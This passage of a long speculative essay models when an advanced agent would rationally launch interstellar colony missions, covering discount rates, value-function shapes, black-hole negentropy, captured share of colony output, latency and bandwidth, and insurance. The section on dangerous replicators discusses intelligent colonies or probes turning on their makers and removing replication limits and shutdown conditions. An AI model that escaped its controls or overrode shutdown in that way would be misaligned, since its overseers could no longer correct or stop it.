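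An impatient agent loses more from the delay itself. At a discount rate of 7 percent, postponing a mission by 44 years removes about 95 percent of its present value. Growth at home has to make up for that loss, which it can do only while the home economy keeps growing.

### What it would take to prevent colonisation

If home growth eventually ends, opportunity cost delays colonisation but doesn't prevent it. In Hanson's model of competing colonists, covered in a later section, colonists also wait for growth to slow before launching.

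A home economy that grew at 2 percent a year forever would still earn far less than the fifty-year mission. The agent would stay home only if g stayed above the break-even rate of the best mission available. For the fifty-year mission, the home economy would have to double about once a year, which would multiply it by about 10^3,100 over 10,000 years.

The source of the growth would also have to exist only at home. Better chips or software would not qualify, because the colony could use the same designs. If the growth came from creating new universes, the agent would have to be able to create them at home but not at the colony, and a second star's matter and energy would have to not help. Nothing in known physics suggests that both conditions would hold.

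An agent that expected such growth could still launch a mission as insurance against being wrong. Once the agent has the Sun's full output, the mission that needs the fewest resources sets home growth back by about 14 nanoseconds. That delay would reduce the agent's future wealth by less than a trillionth if growth never stopped, and if growth did stop, the agent would have a second star.

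## What shape of returns makes colonisation rational

In the investment model so far, a second star's computation is worth exactly as much as the first's. But if an agent already uses the Sun's full output and gets nearly everything it wants from it, a mission that yields far more energy than it uses could be almost worthless to the agent. Whether it is depends on the shape of the agent's returns, and people use the word "returns" for three different curves.

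### Capital, computation and value

The first curve shows how much capital the agent has at each date. Capital grows exponentially while collectors help build more collectors, then levels off when they catch all the starlight. If the agent then spreads outwards at a fixed speed, its capital grows with the cube of time.

The second curve shows how much computation the agent gets from a given amount of resources. For ordinary computers, computation is roughly proportional to resources. Reversible computers lose more energy per operation the faster they run, so a machine's power consumption rises with the square of its speed. Doubling the power supply of a fixed set of machines therefore speeds them up by only about 41 percent. But a second star also provides matter for more machines, so it can double the computation.

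The third curve is the value function, which shows how much the agent values each amount of computation. It is linear if the billionth unit adds as much value as the first, and has diminishing returns if later units add less.

Confusing growth over time with the value of extra resources leads to bad arguments, because a civilisation could grow explosively and still get little value from its latest doubling. In the comments on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Cannell asked why exponential growth should ever peter out. A commenter replied that an S-curve looks just like an exponential until it bends, so past growth can't show which one we are on, and that known physics favours the S-curve. Cannell thought neither fitted and that the pace of change follows something like 1/(B − t), which becomes infinite at date B. This debate is about growth over time, which bears on how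 long an agent should keep investing at home.

A commenter on *Rationalists don't care about the future* summarised Goetz's argument by assuming that utility per unit of space has a maximum because information per unit of space does. The limit on information belongs to the second curve. It limits utility but doesn't show that each new region adds as much utility as the last, which Goetz's calculation also requires. The growth in his model comes entirely from the first curve, and his value function is linear.

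The same commenter noted that market returns give a discount rate for utility only if utility is proportional to money, a simplification he called bad. If each extra unit of wealth is worth less than the last, an agent whose wealth is growing will discount later resources even if it is perfectly patient, because it will be richer when they arrive. Suppose each 1 percent increase in wealth lowers the value of an extra unit by 2 percent. If its wealth grew by 3.45 percent a year, the agent would discount resources at 6.9 percent a year, the rate Goetz used, even though it cared just as much about later years. When growth stopped, its discount rate would fall to zero.

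### A test for any value function

Let V(x) be the value that the agent gets from x units of resources in a year. It has R units a year at home, the colony would add B units a year, and the mission costs C. If all of the colony's output counts as the agent's own, it should launch if

e^(−rT)[V(R+B) − V(R)] > V(R) − V(R−C)

The left-hand side is one year's gain from the colony, discounted for the delay. The right-hand side is the value the agent loses in the year it spends resources on the mission. The discount rate now applies to value, not to resources.

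This version counts only a single year of the colony's output, so it is stricter than it needs to be. For an endless income, the left-hand side is divided by r, as in the launch inequality. If G is the ratio of the yearly gain to the cost,

G = [V(R+B) − V(R)] / [V(R) − V(R−C)]

then the break-even rate satisfies r*·e^(r*T) = G. With V(x) = x, this is the formula from the section on time preference.

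Whether colonisation is rational depends only on how much an agent values a second star relative to the resources a mission uses. An agent that cares very little about a second star may care even less about the tiny part of its first star's output that the mission needs. Diminishing returns reduce the value of both, and usually reduce the value of that output nearly as much as the value of the second star.

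If R and B each equal the Sun's yearly energy output, 1.2 × 10^34 joules, and C is the energy used by the mission that needs the least, 5.5 × 10^18 joules, then G for a linear agent is B/C, or about 2.2 × 10^15.

If V(x) = ln x, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The second star adds ln 2, or 0.69. The mission reduces V by almost exactly C/R, or 4.6 × 10^−16, so G is about 1.5 × 10^15, which is less than a third below its value under linear returns.

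Economists often use a family of value functions with constant relative risk aversion, in which a number γ (gamma) sets how quickly the value of an extra unit falls. Doubling the agent's resources divides that value by 2^γ. The logarithm is the case γ = 1, and for other values

V(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ is above 1 and the colony is as rich as home, the gain and the cost are

V(2R) − V(R) = R^(1−γ)·(1 − 2^(1−γ))/(γ−1)

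V(R) − V(R−C) ≈ C·R^(−γ)

Dividing one by the other gives

G ≈ (R/C)·(1 − 2^(1−γ))/(γ−1)

The factor after R/C is 0.5 for γ = 2 and 0.11 for γ = 10. At γ = 10, a single doubling makes an extra unit worth about a thousandth as much, yet G is still about 2.4 × 10^14. Even at γ = 100, G is about 2 × 10^13.

The last case is V(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), which rises quickly towards a ceiling of 1. Let k be the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year, 5.5 × 10^24 joules. An agent with that much gets 63 percent of all the value it could ever have, and one with ten times as much gets 99.995 percent. The Sun's full output is about two billion times k. The gain and the cost are then

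V(R+B) − V(R) ≈ e^(−R/k)

V(R) − V(R−C) = e^(−R/k)·(e^(C/k) − 1) ≈ e^(−R/k)·C/k

The tiny factor e^(−R/k) cancels, which leaves G ≈ k/C, or about a million.

The break-even rates in the table come from these formulas and assume that the first return arrives after 50 years. The second cost is for the 500-ton replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper bound. Using this replicator raises the energy of the cheapest mission to about a quarter of a second of sunlight.

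| Value function | G for the cheapest mission | r*, cheapest mission | r*, 500-ton replicator | r*, a day of the Sun's output | r*, half a year of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.2 × 10^15 | 71% | 39% | 16% | 6.8% |
| Logarithmic | 1.5 × 10^15 | 71% | 39% | 15% | 5.7% |
| γ = 2 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 70% | 38% | 14% | 4.7% |
| γ = 10 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 67% | 35% | 12% | 0.18% |
| 1 − e^(−x/k) | 1.0 × 10^6 | 30% | 6 × 10^−6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

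For the first three functions, the shape hardly affects the decision until the mission takes a large part of a year's output. At γ = 10, the agent is very reluctant to give up half a year's output at once, although it could reduce the loss by saving for the mission over many years.

The exponential ceiling is much more sensitive to cost. A mission with a 500-ton replicator uses about 17 times k. 

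The agent would still have about two billion times k left after launching the mission. It turns the mission down because value falls off so steeply that the last 17k of its home supply, though worth almost nothing, are worth about 17 million times as much as everything a second star could add. Storing energy for a century before launch would raise the break-even rate to a little over 1 percent. For a mission that uses a day of the Sun's output, the agent would have to store energy for millions of years.

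### Why the next star is always a small step

For these functions, diminishing value doesn't give an agent a point at which another star stops being worth the trouble. An agent with logarithmic value and a million stars gains only a millionth as much from the next star as it would from doubling its stars, but it also loses only a millionth as much value by spending resources on the mission as an agent with one star would. Its G is about 2.2 × 10^15, slightly higher than when it had one star.

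The same happens for any γ. A small enough stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so an agent that adds a little to a large total chooses almost as if its value were linear. Real colonies near the Sun would mostly be small additions, since Proxima Centauri gives off only about 0.16 percent as much power as the Sun. For a star that dim, the linear agent, the logarithmic agent and the agent with γ = 10 all break even at about 59 percent.

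The agent has a strong reason to launch even when γ is above 1. Total value then has an upper limit, but the agent approaches it slowly. The exponential function differs because the agent gets almost all the value it can have from a tiny fraction of one star.

### When a poor agent should wait

The test uses the same R for the cost and the gain, which suits an agent whose home economy has stopped growing. If the economy is still growing, the agent pays for the mission while it is poor and receives the benefit when it is much richer. Diminishing value then weakens the case for an early launch, because extra resources are worth less to a richer agent.

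In a 20-terawatt economy, the mission that needs the least energy takes nearly 1 percent of a year's output. Suppose the economy doubles every year, so that it reaches the Sun's full output before the colony sends anything back. The linear agent's ratio is unchanged. For the logarithmic agent, G falls from 1.5 × 10^15 to about 79, and the break-even rate falls from 71 to 13 percent.

For an agent with γ = 2, G is only about 3 × 10^−12. Even if it didn't discount at all, ten billion years of the colony's output would repay only about 3 percent of what the mission had cost it. It would do best to wait about 19 years, until its output had grown almost 700,000-fold, and launch then. The linear agent would launch straight away. (These figures are calculated from the model.)

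For agents with ordinary diminishing returns, the shape of the value function mostly affects when they launch, because growth at home soon makes the mission cheap enough for all of them.

### What the million-to-one ratio hides

For an agent with the exponential ceiling, both quantities in the ratio are extremely small, so even a ratio of a million is not decisive. With the Sun's full output, the agent falls short of its ceiling by e^(−R/k), a decimal point followed by about 950 million zeros before the first nonzero digit. No number of further stars could add more than that.

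The break-even rate of 30 percent therefore holds only if the mission uses only surplus energy and has no other effect on anything the agent cares about. A one in 10^100 chance that the colony would return as an enemy and destroy the agent would outweigh everything the colony could compute, and so would a moment of attention that the agent would have preferred to spend on something else.

The same arithmetic can favour launching. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilisation with only a few stars is vulnerable to nearby supernovas and gamma-ray bursts. If such a disaster destroyed the home system, a surviving colony could give the agent almost the maximum value instead of none. To this agent, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that is worth far more than the extra computation a second star would provide while the first is safe.

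An agent of this kind should decide almost entirely on safety, by judging whether a colony is more likely to save it or to harm it, and the number of joules would be irrelevant. A backup at Proxima might be close enough to be destroyed by the same supernova, so the agent might have to place it much further away and accept a longer delay. The backup has value to a selfish agent only if what survives there is in some sense the agent itself.

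An agent is indifferent to more resources only if all its wants are limited, so one small unbounded want can also change the answer. Suppose its main want has the exponential ceiling, but it also places a tiny linear value on extra computation, perhaps because it enjoys having more digits of pi. At the Sun's full output, the main want is so nearly satisfied that the linear part determines both what the agent gains and what it gives up, and G returns to about 2.2 × 10^15. The absolute gain is still small, so a modest risk could outweigh it.

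### Full satiation

A fully satiated agent has a value function that is flat above some level of resources. If it can fund the mission and stay above that level, the mission neither lowers nor raises the value it gets. The ratio in the test is then zero divided by zero, which gives no reason to launch. The agent would be indifferent between sending a thousand probes and none, so in practice any inconvenience would be enough to stop it from launching.

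How long satiation lasts depends on whether the agent wants a fixed total or a fixed amount every year.

An agent that wants a fixed total, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, can stop once it reaches that total. An agent that wants k joules every year for as long as possible is satiated only in the short run. If it could store the Sun's lifetime output without loss, it could live on it for about 2 × 10^19 years. A second such star would double that time. An agent that doesn't discount would value the extra years as much as the earlier ones, so it would launch just as a linear agent would.

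Almost any discounting would remove that reason, because the extra years come so late. At a discount rate of one part in 10^18 a year, they would be worth less than a billionth of their undiscounted value. If the agent couldn't store energy for that long, it would need a new star when its own burned out, but it could wait billions of years before sending a mission. It would gain little by leaving sooner unless it was worried about safety or about someone else taking the stars first.

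### Increasing returns to gathered mass

With increasing returns, each extra unit of resources is worth more than the one before. A physical example appears in the comments on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*. One commenter raised the race to exploit new territory that Hanson models in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Another replied that cooperating would support more conscious experience than burning the commons, because negentropy, which agents use up when they erase bits, "scales quadratically with mass/energy".

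The idea is older than that reply. Hanson had argued on a mailing list that the real resource is negentropy, not free energy. Dai (1997), in *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, replied that free energy F can extract at most F/T of negentropy from a source at temperature T, so a colder source yields more for the same energy. In a later message with the same title, Dai (1998) recalled Hanson's point that the maximum entropy of most ordinary matter is proportional to its mass, and contrasted this with black holes.

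A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass M, because its temperature is inversely proportional to M. Adding energy dE to something at temperature T raises its entropy by dE/T, so each extra kilogram adds entropy in proportion to the mass already there. Adding this up from zero mass gives a total proportional to M².

A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10^−8 K. By Landauer's formula, a joule spent on sending waste entropy into it could erase about 50 million times as many bits as a joule spent on sending it into the sky today. The hole's total entropy is about 1.5 × 10^77 bits. (These figures come from the standard formulas for black holes.)

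If an agent could use all of this, combining the matter of two Sun-like stars would give it four units of computation, while keeping them apart would give it two. Combining them would be worthwhile as long as more than about 41 percent of the second star's mass arrived.

Increasing returns don't favour staying at home. An agent that stays has only one star's matter, and it has to send a probe to a second star to collect that star's matter too. With increasing returns, the probe would then start sending the star home instead of building computers around it.

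An agent would have to be very patient to wait for matter shipped from Proxima. At a thousandth of the speed of light, the matter's kinetic energy would be only about half a millionth of its mass-energy, but the trip would take 4,200 years. Adding a second star's matter to the first star's gives three extra units, compared with one if the colony uses it locally. On these figures, the agent should wait only if its discount rate is below about 0.026 percent a year.

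An agent's value function may also cancel the advantage. If the agent values the logarithm of its computation, value grows only logarithmically with mass, because ln(M²) = 2 ln M. The agent still prefers combining the two stars, but each doubling of mass adds the same value as the last.

An agent may be able to use only part of a black hole's entropy. Bennett and colleagues also measure resources by negentropy, but they consider matter that reaches a common temperature without collapsing under gravity, so their argument doesn't directly support the square law. Using a black hole with the Sun's mass at full efficiency would also be slow, because radiation cold enough to do so would carry in only something like a hundred bits a second. Warmer radiation would carry bits in faster but erase fewer per joule. Lowering matter into the hole might avoid some of this problem, but the square law is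 best treated as an upper limit for agents with an extraordinary amount of time.

### Contests at home

A contest can produce increasing returns without any unusual physics. If two rivals are fighting over the home system and the stronger will take everything, the unit of capital that puts one ahead is worth the whole system. An agent in that position might reasonably refuse to spare anything for a probe. *Space races*, a follow-up to the six-hours study, raises the related question of how to expand when the competitor is another part of one's own civilisation.

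Suppose the two rivals each control half of a 20-terawatt economy, and an agent with resources R facing a rival with resources X wins with probability

R^10/(R^10 + X^10)

The rivals start with equal chances. The cheapest mission takes about 1.7 percent of one rival's yearly output, which reduces its chance of winning from 50 to about 45.6 percent. (The contest is an invented example, and the figures are calculated from it.)

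Whether launching now is worth it depends on whether the agent would keep the colony after losing at home. If each star counts as one unit and there is no discounting, waiting to launch until after a victory gives the agent an expected 0.5 × 2, or 1 unit. If the winner at home also takes the colony, launching now gives 0.456 × 2, or about 0.91 units, so the agent should wait. If the agent would keep the colony even after losing, launching now gives 0.456 + 1, or about 1.46 units, so it should launch immediately.

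The last unit of capital is very valuable only while the contest is close. An agent with half its rival's resources would have about one chance in a thousand of winning, so it would lose almost nothing by spending some of its own resources on a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg list escape from a dominant group among the likely motives for expansion, and a selfish agent that expected to lose would have that motive.

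In a close contest that never ends, the mission takes a smaller and smaller share of each rival's resources as the economy grows. Once each rival had half the Sun's output, the mission would reduce its chance of winning by only about 2 × 10^−15. Saving the energy would then no longer justify staying at home, although either rival might still fear what a colony could do to it, or want to stop the other from founding one.

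The final table assumes that the first return comes after 50 years and that all of the colony's output counts as the agent's own. The right-hand column gives the answer if research, construction and launch together use as much energy as the Sun puts out in a day.

| Shape of returns | With the cheapest mission | If the mission costs a day of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value | Launch | Wait until home is large enough, then launch |
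| Logarithmic value, or constant γ | Wait if home is still poor and γ is high, then launch | Wait longer, then launch |
| Ceiling approached exponentially | Launch only if it is safe | Stay, unless the colony makes the agent safer |
| Full satiation | Stay, unless for safety or a longer life | The same |
| Computation grows with the square of gathered mass | Launch, and bring the matter together if very patient | Wait until home is large enough, then do the same |
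| Close contest in which the winner takes the colony too | Wait until the contest is settled | The same |
| Contest that the agent expects to lose | Launch if it can keep the colony | Launch if it can also afford to |

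## What a distant colony is worth to the agent that sent it

Most of the calculations so far have counted all of a colony's output as the agent's own, so the captured share, φ, has been 1. But the colony does its computing light-years from the agent that sent it. How much of that computing benefits the agent depends on whom the agent counts as itself and on what the colony does for it.

### Whom the agent counts as itself

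Suppose a probe founds a colony around a star like the Sun. The colony uses 1 percent of its output for research for the sender, which saves the sender the same amount of computation at home. Another 19 percent goes to running copies of the sender's mind that travelled with the probe. The other 80 percent runs different minds that have the kinds of thoughts and experiences the sender likes.

| What the sender counts as its own benefit | What qualifies | φ |
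|---|---|---|
| Only what it experiences at the moment of launch | Nothing | 0 |
| Whatever benefits the mind at home, now or later | The research | 0.01 |
| The same, plus the experiences of its copies | The research and the copies | 0.20 |
| Any computation of a kind it likes | Everything | 1 |

An agent that cared only about the present moment would never invest in anything. Most people would still call an agent self-interested if it cared about its future self, and to that agent the colony is worth whatever it sends back that reaches home.

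Exact copies are a harder case. A copy is certain to match the sender only at launch. If it kept having exactly the same thoughts as the sender, some agents would see no gain in the repetition. A copy that lived its own life would soon share only old memories with the sender. The sender could pause the copy until the colony was ready, but the two would still diverge once the copy woke.

An agent that values a kind of experience regardless of who has it is hardly selfish in the everyday sense, though it may not care at all about anyone else's goals. The agent can't determine by measurement which of these views is correct, because the answer is part of what it wants. It can often decide about a mission anyway, because it needs only a very small share to justify the mission.

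### The smallest share that justifies a mission

Rearranging the launch inequality gives the smallest captured share that makes a mission worthwhile:

φ_min = (C/F)·r·e^(rT)

The table applies this to a colony with one Sun's worth of energy. "None" means that even the colony's whole output would not repay the mission. All the shares are calculated from the model.

| Discount rate | Cheapest mission, 50 years | Cheapest mission, 500 years | Cheapest mission, 5,000 years | A day of the Sun's output, 50 years | A day of the Sun's output, 500 years |
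|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.8 × 10^−19 | 7.6 × 10^−19 | 6.8 × 10^−17 | 2.9 × 10^−6 | 4.5 × 10^−6 |
| 2% | 2.5 × 10^−17 | 2.0 × 10^−13 | None | 1.5 × 10^−4 | None |
| 7% | 1.1 × 10^−15 | 0.051 | None | 0.0063 | None |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10^−12 | None | None | None | None |

At a 7 percent discount rate, the cheapest fifty-year mission is worthwhile if the sender captures at least about 400 gigawatts of the colony's output. The research in the example is worth about nine trillion times that amount.

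The definition of self-interest changes the decision only when delay or cost leaves little margin. At a rate of 7 percent with a wait of 500 years, the sender needs about 5 percent of the output to justify launching. An agent that counts only the research should then stay at home, while one that also counts its copies should launch.

### What the colony can send home

Shulman's case relies on information goods, such as research and designs, which can come from any work that divides into parallel searches. He adds that the home system would save energy if it would otherwise have devoted even a trivial share of its resources to such work.

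If an agent using the Sun's full output devotes 1 percent of it to problems that a colony around a similar star could solve equally well, the colony can free that 1 percent for other uses, so φ is at least about 0.01. In the model, at a discount rate of 7 percent, the fifty-year mission that needs the fewest resources is worthwhile even if the agent devotes only one part in 10^15 of its computation to such problems.

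The agent also has to trust what the colony sends back. Checking a formal proof is far easier than finding one, but a design for a better mind might contain something harmful that no test at home would reveal.

Physical goods are harder to send. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) explains the Fermi paradox by ordinary limits on technology and motivation, and sees little benefit in bringing objects back. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) argues that people should move to the resources they need, since those resources weigh far more than the people do.

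Shulman agrees that shipping is wasteful, and estimates that a fast shipment might deliver anywhere from half to less than a thousandth of the energy needed to send it. But even a poor return could benefit an agent that would otherwise get no energy from that star at all. Slow shipments waste much less. At a thousandth of the speed of light, accelerating hydrogen takes about one 14,000th of the energy that the hydrogen would release by fusion. But with a 4,200-year trip from Proxima, the agent would need a discount rate below about 0.9 percent, even if the deliveries eventually matched the Sun's full output. (Both figures are calculated.)

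Shulman also suggests that minds could move to other systems as the Sun ages. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues for staying, because a highly optimised civilisation could make its local resources last for cosmological lengths of time, and most motives for building an empire would disappear once it was no longer biological. An agent that wants as much computation as possible still has a non-biological motive to expand. But Ćirković has a good point about timing, because an escape route needed in five billion years is worth investing in now only at a discount rate below about one part in 100 million a year (calculated from the model).

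### Latency and bandwidth

Cannell thought that a colony ten light-years away would be more or less inaccessible to very fast minds, because messages would take too long to arrive (latency) and too little data would arrive each second (bandwidth).

No technology can send a message faster than light. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson calculates that a mind running a million times faster than a person would wait 20 million subjective years for a reply from ten light-years away. A reader answered that Magellan's backers would not have sat idle during his three-year expedition, and that a faster mind could manage more projects at once.

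Latency makes conversation with a distant colony impractical, but it delays a one-way stream of results only once. After the first signal arrives, the rest follow as fast as the colony sends them. Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, points out that communication can be useful without being a dialogue. We would be glad to have recordings of Sophocles' plays from his own time, even though we couldn't reply.

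Some results would be out of date when they arrived. If the home system would make a discovery within ten years anyway, a colony ten light-years away can't help by making it today. Answers to very long searches would lose the least value from the delay. Entertainment might lose the most, since a fast audience would have had ten million subjective years to change its tastes.

Latency would also be a problem within the solar system. Henson says that for minds running a million times faster than ours, a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit would take 2,169 subjective years, too long for a single political community. The figure should be about 63 years, because light makes the round trip in 33 minutes. That delay still gives him reason to expect fast minds to live close together. His proposed community of 28 million uploaded people fits in a sphere 300 metres across in the deep ocean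 and uses about 540 gigawatts, roughly 10^−15 of the Sun's output, so, like a single fast mind, it would have little need for a second star.

Bandwidth is a separate limit. The sizes and the first two columns of times below come from Hippke, and the last column is calculated.

| Item | Size in bytes | Time at 1 megabit a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second | The gigabit time as a mind a million times faster experiences it |
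|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 10^6 | 10 seconds | Under a second | About 2 hours |
| Video or genome | 10^9 | 2 hours | 10 seconds | About 3 months |
| Brain | 10^15 | 250 years | 90 days | About 250,000 years |

The agent can increase bandwidth by adding relays, because doubling the distance cuts the data rate to a quarter. Ten equal hops with the same equipment at each would carry a hundred times as much data as one long link. The colony could also send data engraved in solid matter, which Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, call a more efficient form of interstellar travel. Such a package could carry an enormous amount of data, but it would arrive later than a radio signal.

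No link could carry everything a colony computed, however. At the Landauer limit for the temperature of today's cosmic microwave background, a Sun-like star could power about 4 × 10^56 bit erasures a year. A link running at one gigabit per second carries about 3 × 10^16 bits a year, so each bit sent home could result from about 10^40 erasures (calculated from Landauer's formula). The colony can send the mind at home short answers to problems that need long computations, but it can't share most of its experience.

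### Loyalty and property rights

A colony may also stop sending anything back. Radiation could alter a probe's programs and change its objectives, according to a Science Frontiers digest of letters published in *Physics Today* in 1982. Wiley replies that engineers already copy data with almost no undetected errors. He cites a suggestion by the physicist Frank Tipler, an early advocate of self-replicating probes, that designers could make a probe unable to function if its copy contained a mistake. A simple checksum, a number calculated from a file to reveal changes in it, might be enough.

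A checksum is a good answer to accidental damage, but it shows only that a file hasn't changed. An intelligent colony could keep the file intact and still come to interpret the goals in it differently. Wiley himself wants probes at least as intelligent as people, and suggests that interstellar colonisation may in effect create new species. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012) is more hopeful about relations between such descendants, because their common origin might give them some shared ethical views.

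Property rights would be hard to enforce. Hanson observes in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that everything would slow down if distant colonists had to wait for central approval of their decisions or took an equal part in government. One of his readers adds that a governor and garrison 25 light-years away would have little reason to obey orders from home. Shulman suggests that extraordinarily stable artificial intelligence might keep agreements about these rights in force.

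The sender may not need loyalty to last long, though. If the colony has a constant yearly chance, δ (delta), of breaking off contact for good, the sender should discount income from the colony at r + δ, where r is its usual discount rate. With a captured share of 1 percent, the cheapest fifty-year mission breaks even at a total discount rate of 62 percent. A sender with a usual rate of 7 percent could therefore accept a 55 percent chance each year, starting at launch, that the colony would break away.

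Once the colony reaches full output, 1 percent of that output repays the launch energy in about 50 microseconds, even after discounting at 7 percent for fifty years. If the mission costs a day of the Sun's output, the colony has to stay loyal for about 14 years. (All these figures are calculated from the model.)

### When the colony is only a trading partner

If the colony treats its sender like anyone else in the home system, Shulman notes, founding it is a public good, which benefits people who didn't pay for it as much as those who did. Each person at home might then wait for someone else to launch the probe, even though everyone might gain from the trade.

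If launch energy is the only cost, this hardly matters. At 7 percent, a benefit worth 1 percent of the colony's output could be split among about nine trillion equal owners, and any one of them would still gain by paying for the whole mission.

But if the mission costs a day of the Sun's output, the sender needs a share of 0.63 percent. A single owner who captured 1 percent would pay. Two equal owners would capture 0.5 percent each, so neither would pay alone, although both would gain by splitting the cost. (These results are also calculated from the model.)

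Shulman expects that a large government could still find the mission worthwhile, and that wealthy people might fund one to join it as colonists. A loyal colony could also encrypt its results so that only the sender could read them.

### Rivals and dangerous replicators

If a colony neglects its sender, the sender loses little more than the resources it used for the launch, but if the colony attacks, the sender could lose everything. Wiley reports that Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. They reasoned that a mutated probe might destroy the home planet, or escape the limits on its reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

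Wiley compares this danger to cancer. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He infers that even without careful engineering, the risk for the whole galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

The comparison probably understates the danger, because it counts one replication per star. Each colony would also have to copy the machines that build its industry. If each colony made 100,000 of these machines, there would be as many replications as cell divisions in a body, and the advantage would disappear. An intelligent probe could also turn against its makers without any copying error. Ellery (2022) says in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the wider debate between Sagan and Tipler produced no clear winner.

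Corbet thinks civilisations would hold back for two ordinary reasons. They would fear what a vast number of probably intelligent probes might become, and they would learn less from each new star they visited. The second reason applies to explorers who want scientific knowledge but not to an agent that wants computation, since every star supplies energy. The fear applies to both, and Corbet notes that people already have similar worries about artificial intelligence.

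Colonies could become dangerous without malfunctioning. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018) argues that space colonisation could increase the chance of human annihilation because colonies would develop their own cultures and governments. Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* considers whether a cosmic government could keep the peace among them, as Thomas Hobbes thought a powerful state could among individuals. Distance would make this difficult, for the reason Hanson gives. He expects central authorities to be tempted to ban colonisation beyond some manageable limit, because colonies could outcompete industries at home and a single uncontrolled colony could undo the success of all the others.

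The model can include this risk. Let q be a small probability that the colony takes over the home system at about the time its first results would have arrived, and let R be the home system's yearly output. The gain and the possible loss then begin at the same time, so the discount rate and the delay cancel. Ignoring the small cost of the mission, the agent should launch if

φF > qR

For a star like the Sun, an agent should send a colony only if the share it captures is larger than the probability that the colony will conquer it. If the agent captures 1 percent, the highest acceptable probability is 1 percent for a star like the Sun and about one in 60,000 for a star as dim as Proxima. Both limits are far stricter than most of those set by the energy needed to launch the colony, so fear of the colony is a better reason for a selfish agent to stay at home.

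Limiting replication would help, because later generations of probes add to the danger and may send little back to the original sender. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), which proposes an explanation of the Fermi paradox, recommends limiting each probe to a small, fixed number of offspring, with local audits and conditions for shutting down. Such controls seem feasible for simple probes, but they are less reassuring for a colony clever enough to remove them, since any order to shut down would take years to arrive.

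### Insurance against disaster at home

Danger can also be a reason to launch. Wiley argues that each new colony raises the chance that some society survives, because disasters would have difficulty spreading between stars. Ivliev expresses the insurance motive as a condition:

pV > c

Here p is the probability per billion years of a disaster that would wipe out or reset a civilisation confined to one place. V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, measured in the same units as c, which is the share of its energy budget that the backup programme uses. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, less than a 100,000th of the energy of the least energy-intensive mission considered here. With c so low, even a small risk would justify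 some backups.

The condition ignores the chance that the backup fails and doesn't discount for delay. The launch inequality shows more clearly what insurance adds. An agent discounts its income at home for the risk of being destroyed there. If it counts a colony's copies as itself, it should discount their experiences only for dangers to the colony, because those experiences continue after the home system is gone.

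Suppose a perfectly patient agent faces a 2 percent yearly risk at home but expects the probe and the colony to face 0.1 percent a year. If it counts only the mind at home, it discounts at 2 percent, and no mission with a 5,000-year wait is worthwhile. If it counts the copies, it discounts their output at 0.1 percent and needs less than 10^−16 of the colony's output (calculated from the model).

Shulman thinks that isolated bases in Antarctica or under the sea would, for some time, protect a civilisation more cheaply than space colonies. Once an agent has spread through its home system, a colony at another star would protect it mainly against disasters that destroy the whole system, including wars.

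### A backup that the agent never experiences

Ivliev argues that an advanced civilisation should send out backups unless it faces no risk of a local disaster or places no value on the long term. This is a reply to those who argue that such a civilisation would put everything into more efficient computing at home. A selfish agent has a third possible exception, because it may not regard the backup as itself, in which case a colony that outlives it would benefit someone else.

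The agent would, however, have to explain why it expects to survive an ordinary pause. If it shut down for fifty years and restarted on new hardware with the same memories, it would probably say that it had survived. A copy restored at Proxima after the original's destruction is in much the same position. But the copy could have been running while the original was still alive, and the original would not have felt what the copy felt.

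An agent might therefore count the copy as itself only once the original is gone. Suppose the agent has a pure time preference of 1 percent a year and its home system has a 0.1 percent chance of being destroyed each year. A perfectly safe colony whose first output arrives after fifty years is then worth about eight years of the colony's full output to the agent today, compared with about 61 years if the copy always counts (calculated from the model). Eight years of a star's output is still about 3,000 times what a mission uses if it takes one day's output.

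A backup also becomes outdated. Even with constant radio updates, a copy at Proxima would lack the original's last 4.2 years of memories. A mind running at human speed might accept that loss, but one running a million times faster would lose 4.2 million subjective years. At that speed, a copy near Neptune would lack fewer than 500 subjective years, but a disaster that destroyed the whole home system would destroy that copy too.

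## Many agents, selection and the evidence of an empty sky

An agent that turns down a mission decides only for itself. If ten thousand agents share a home system and one of them launches a self-replicating probe, the probe's descendants may reach every nearby star, whatever the other 9,999 wanted.

### One willing launcher

Several readers of *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* raised this objection with Cannell. One argued that unless a single agent dominates completely, somebody will almost certainly expand beyond the Earth, so it hardly matters what most minds want. Another thought that Cannell's own prediction that fast minds will split into many isolated cultures made a dissenter more likely. If each of the Earth's 126 billion acres had its own culture, this reader would be very surprised if none of them ever went into space.

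If n agents decide independently, and each has a probability p of launching, the chance that nobody launches is

(1 − p)^n

If each of ten thousand agents has a one in a thousand chance of launching, the chance that they all stay is about one in 22,000. With 126 billion cultures, all of them staying is more likely than not only if each culture's chance of launching is below about one in 180 billion. (Both figures are calculated from the formula.) Few agents would lack the resources to launch. Once the home economy uses the Sun's full output, an agent that owns a billionth of that output collects enough energy for the least energy-intensive launch every 14 seconds.

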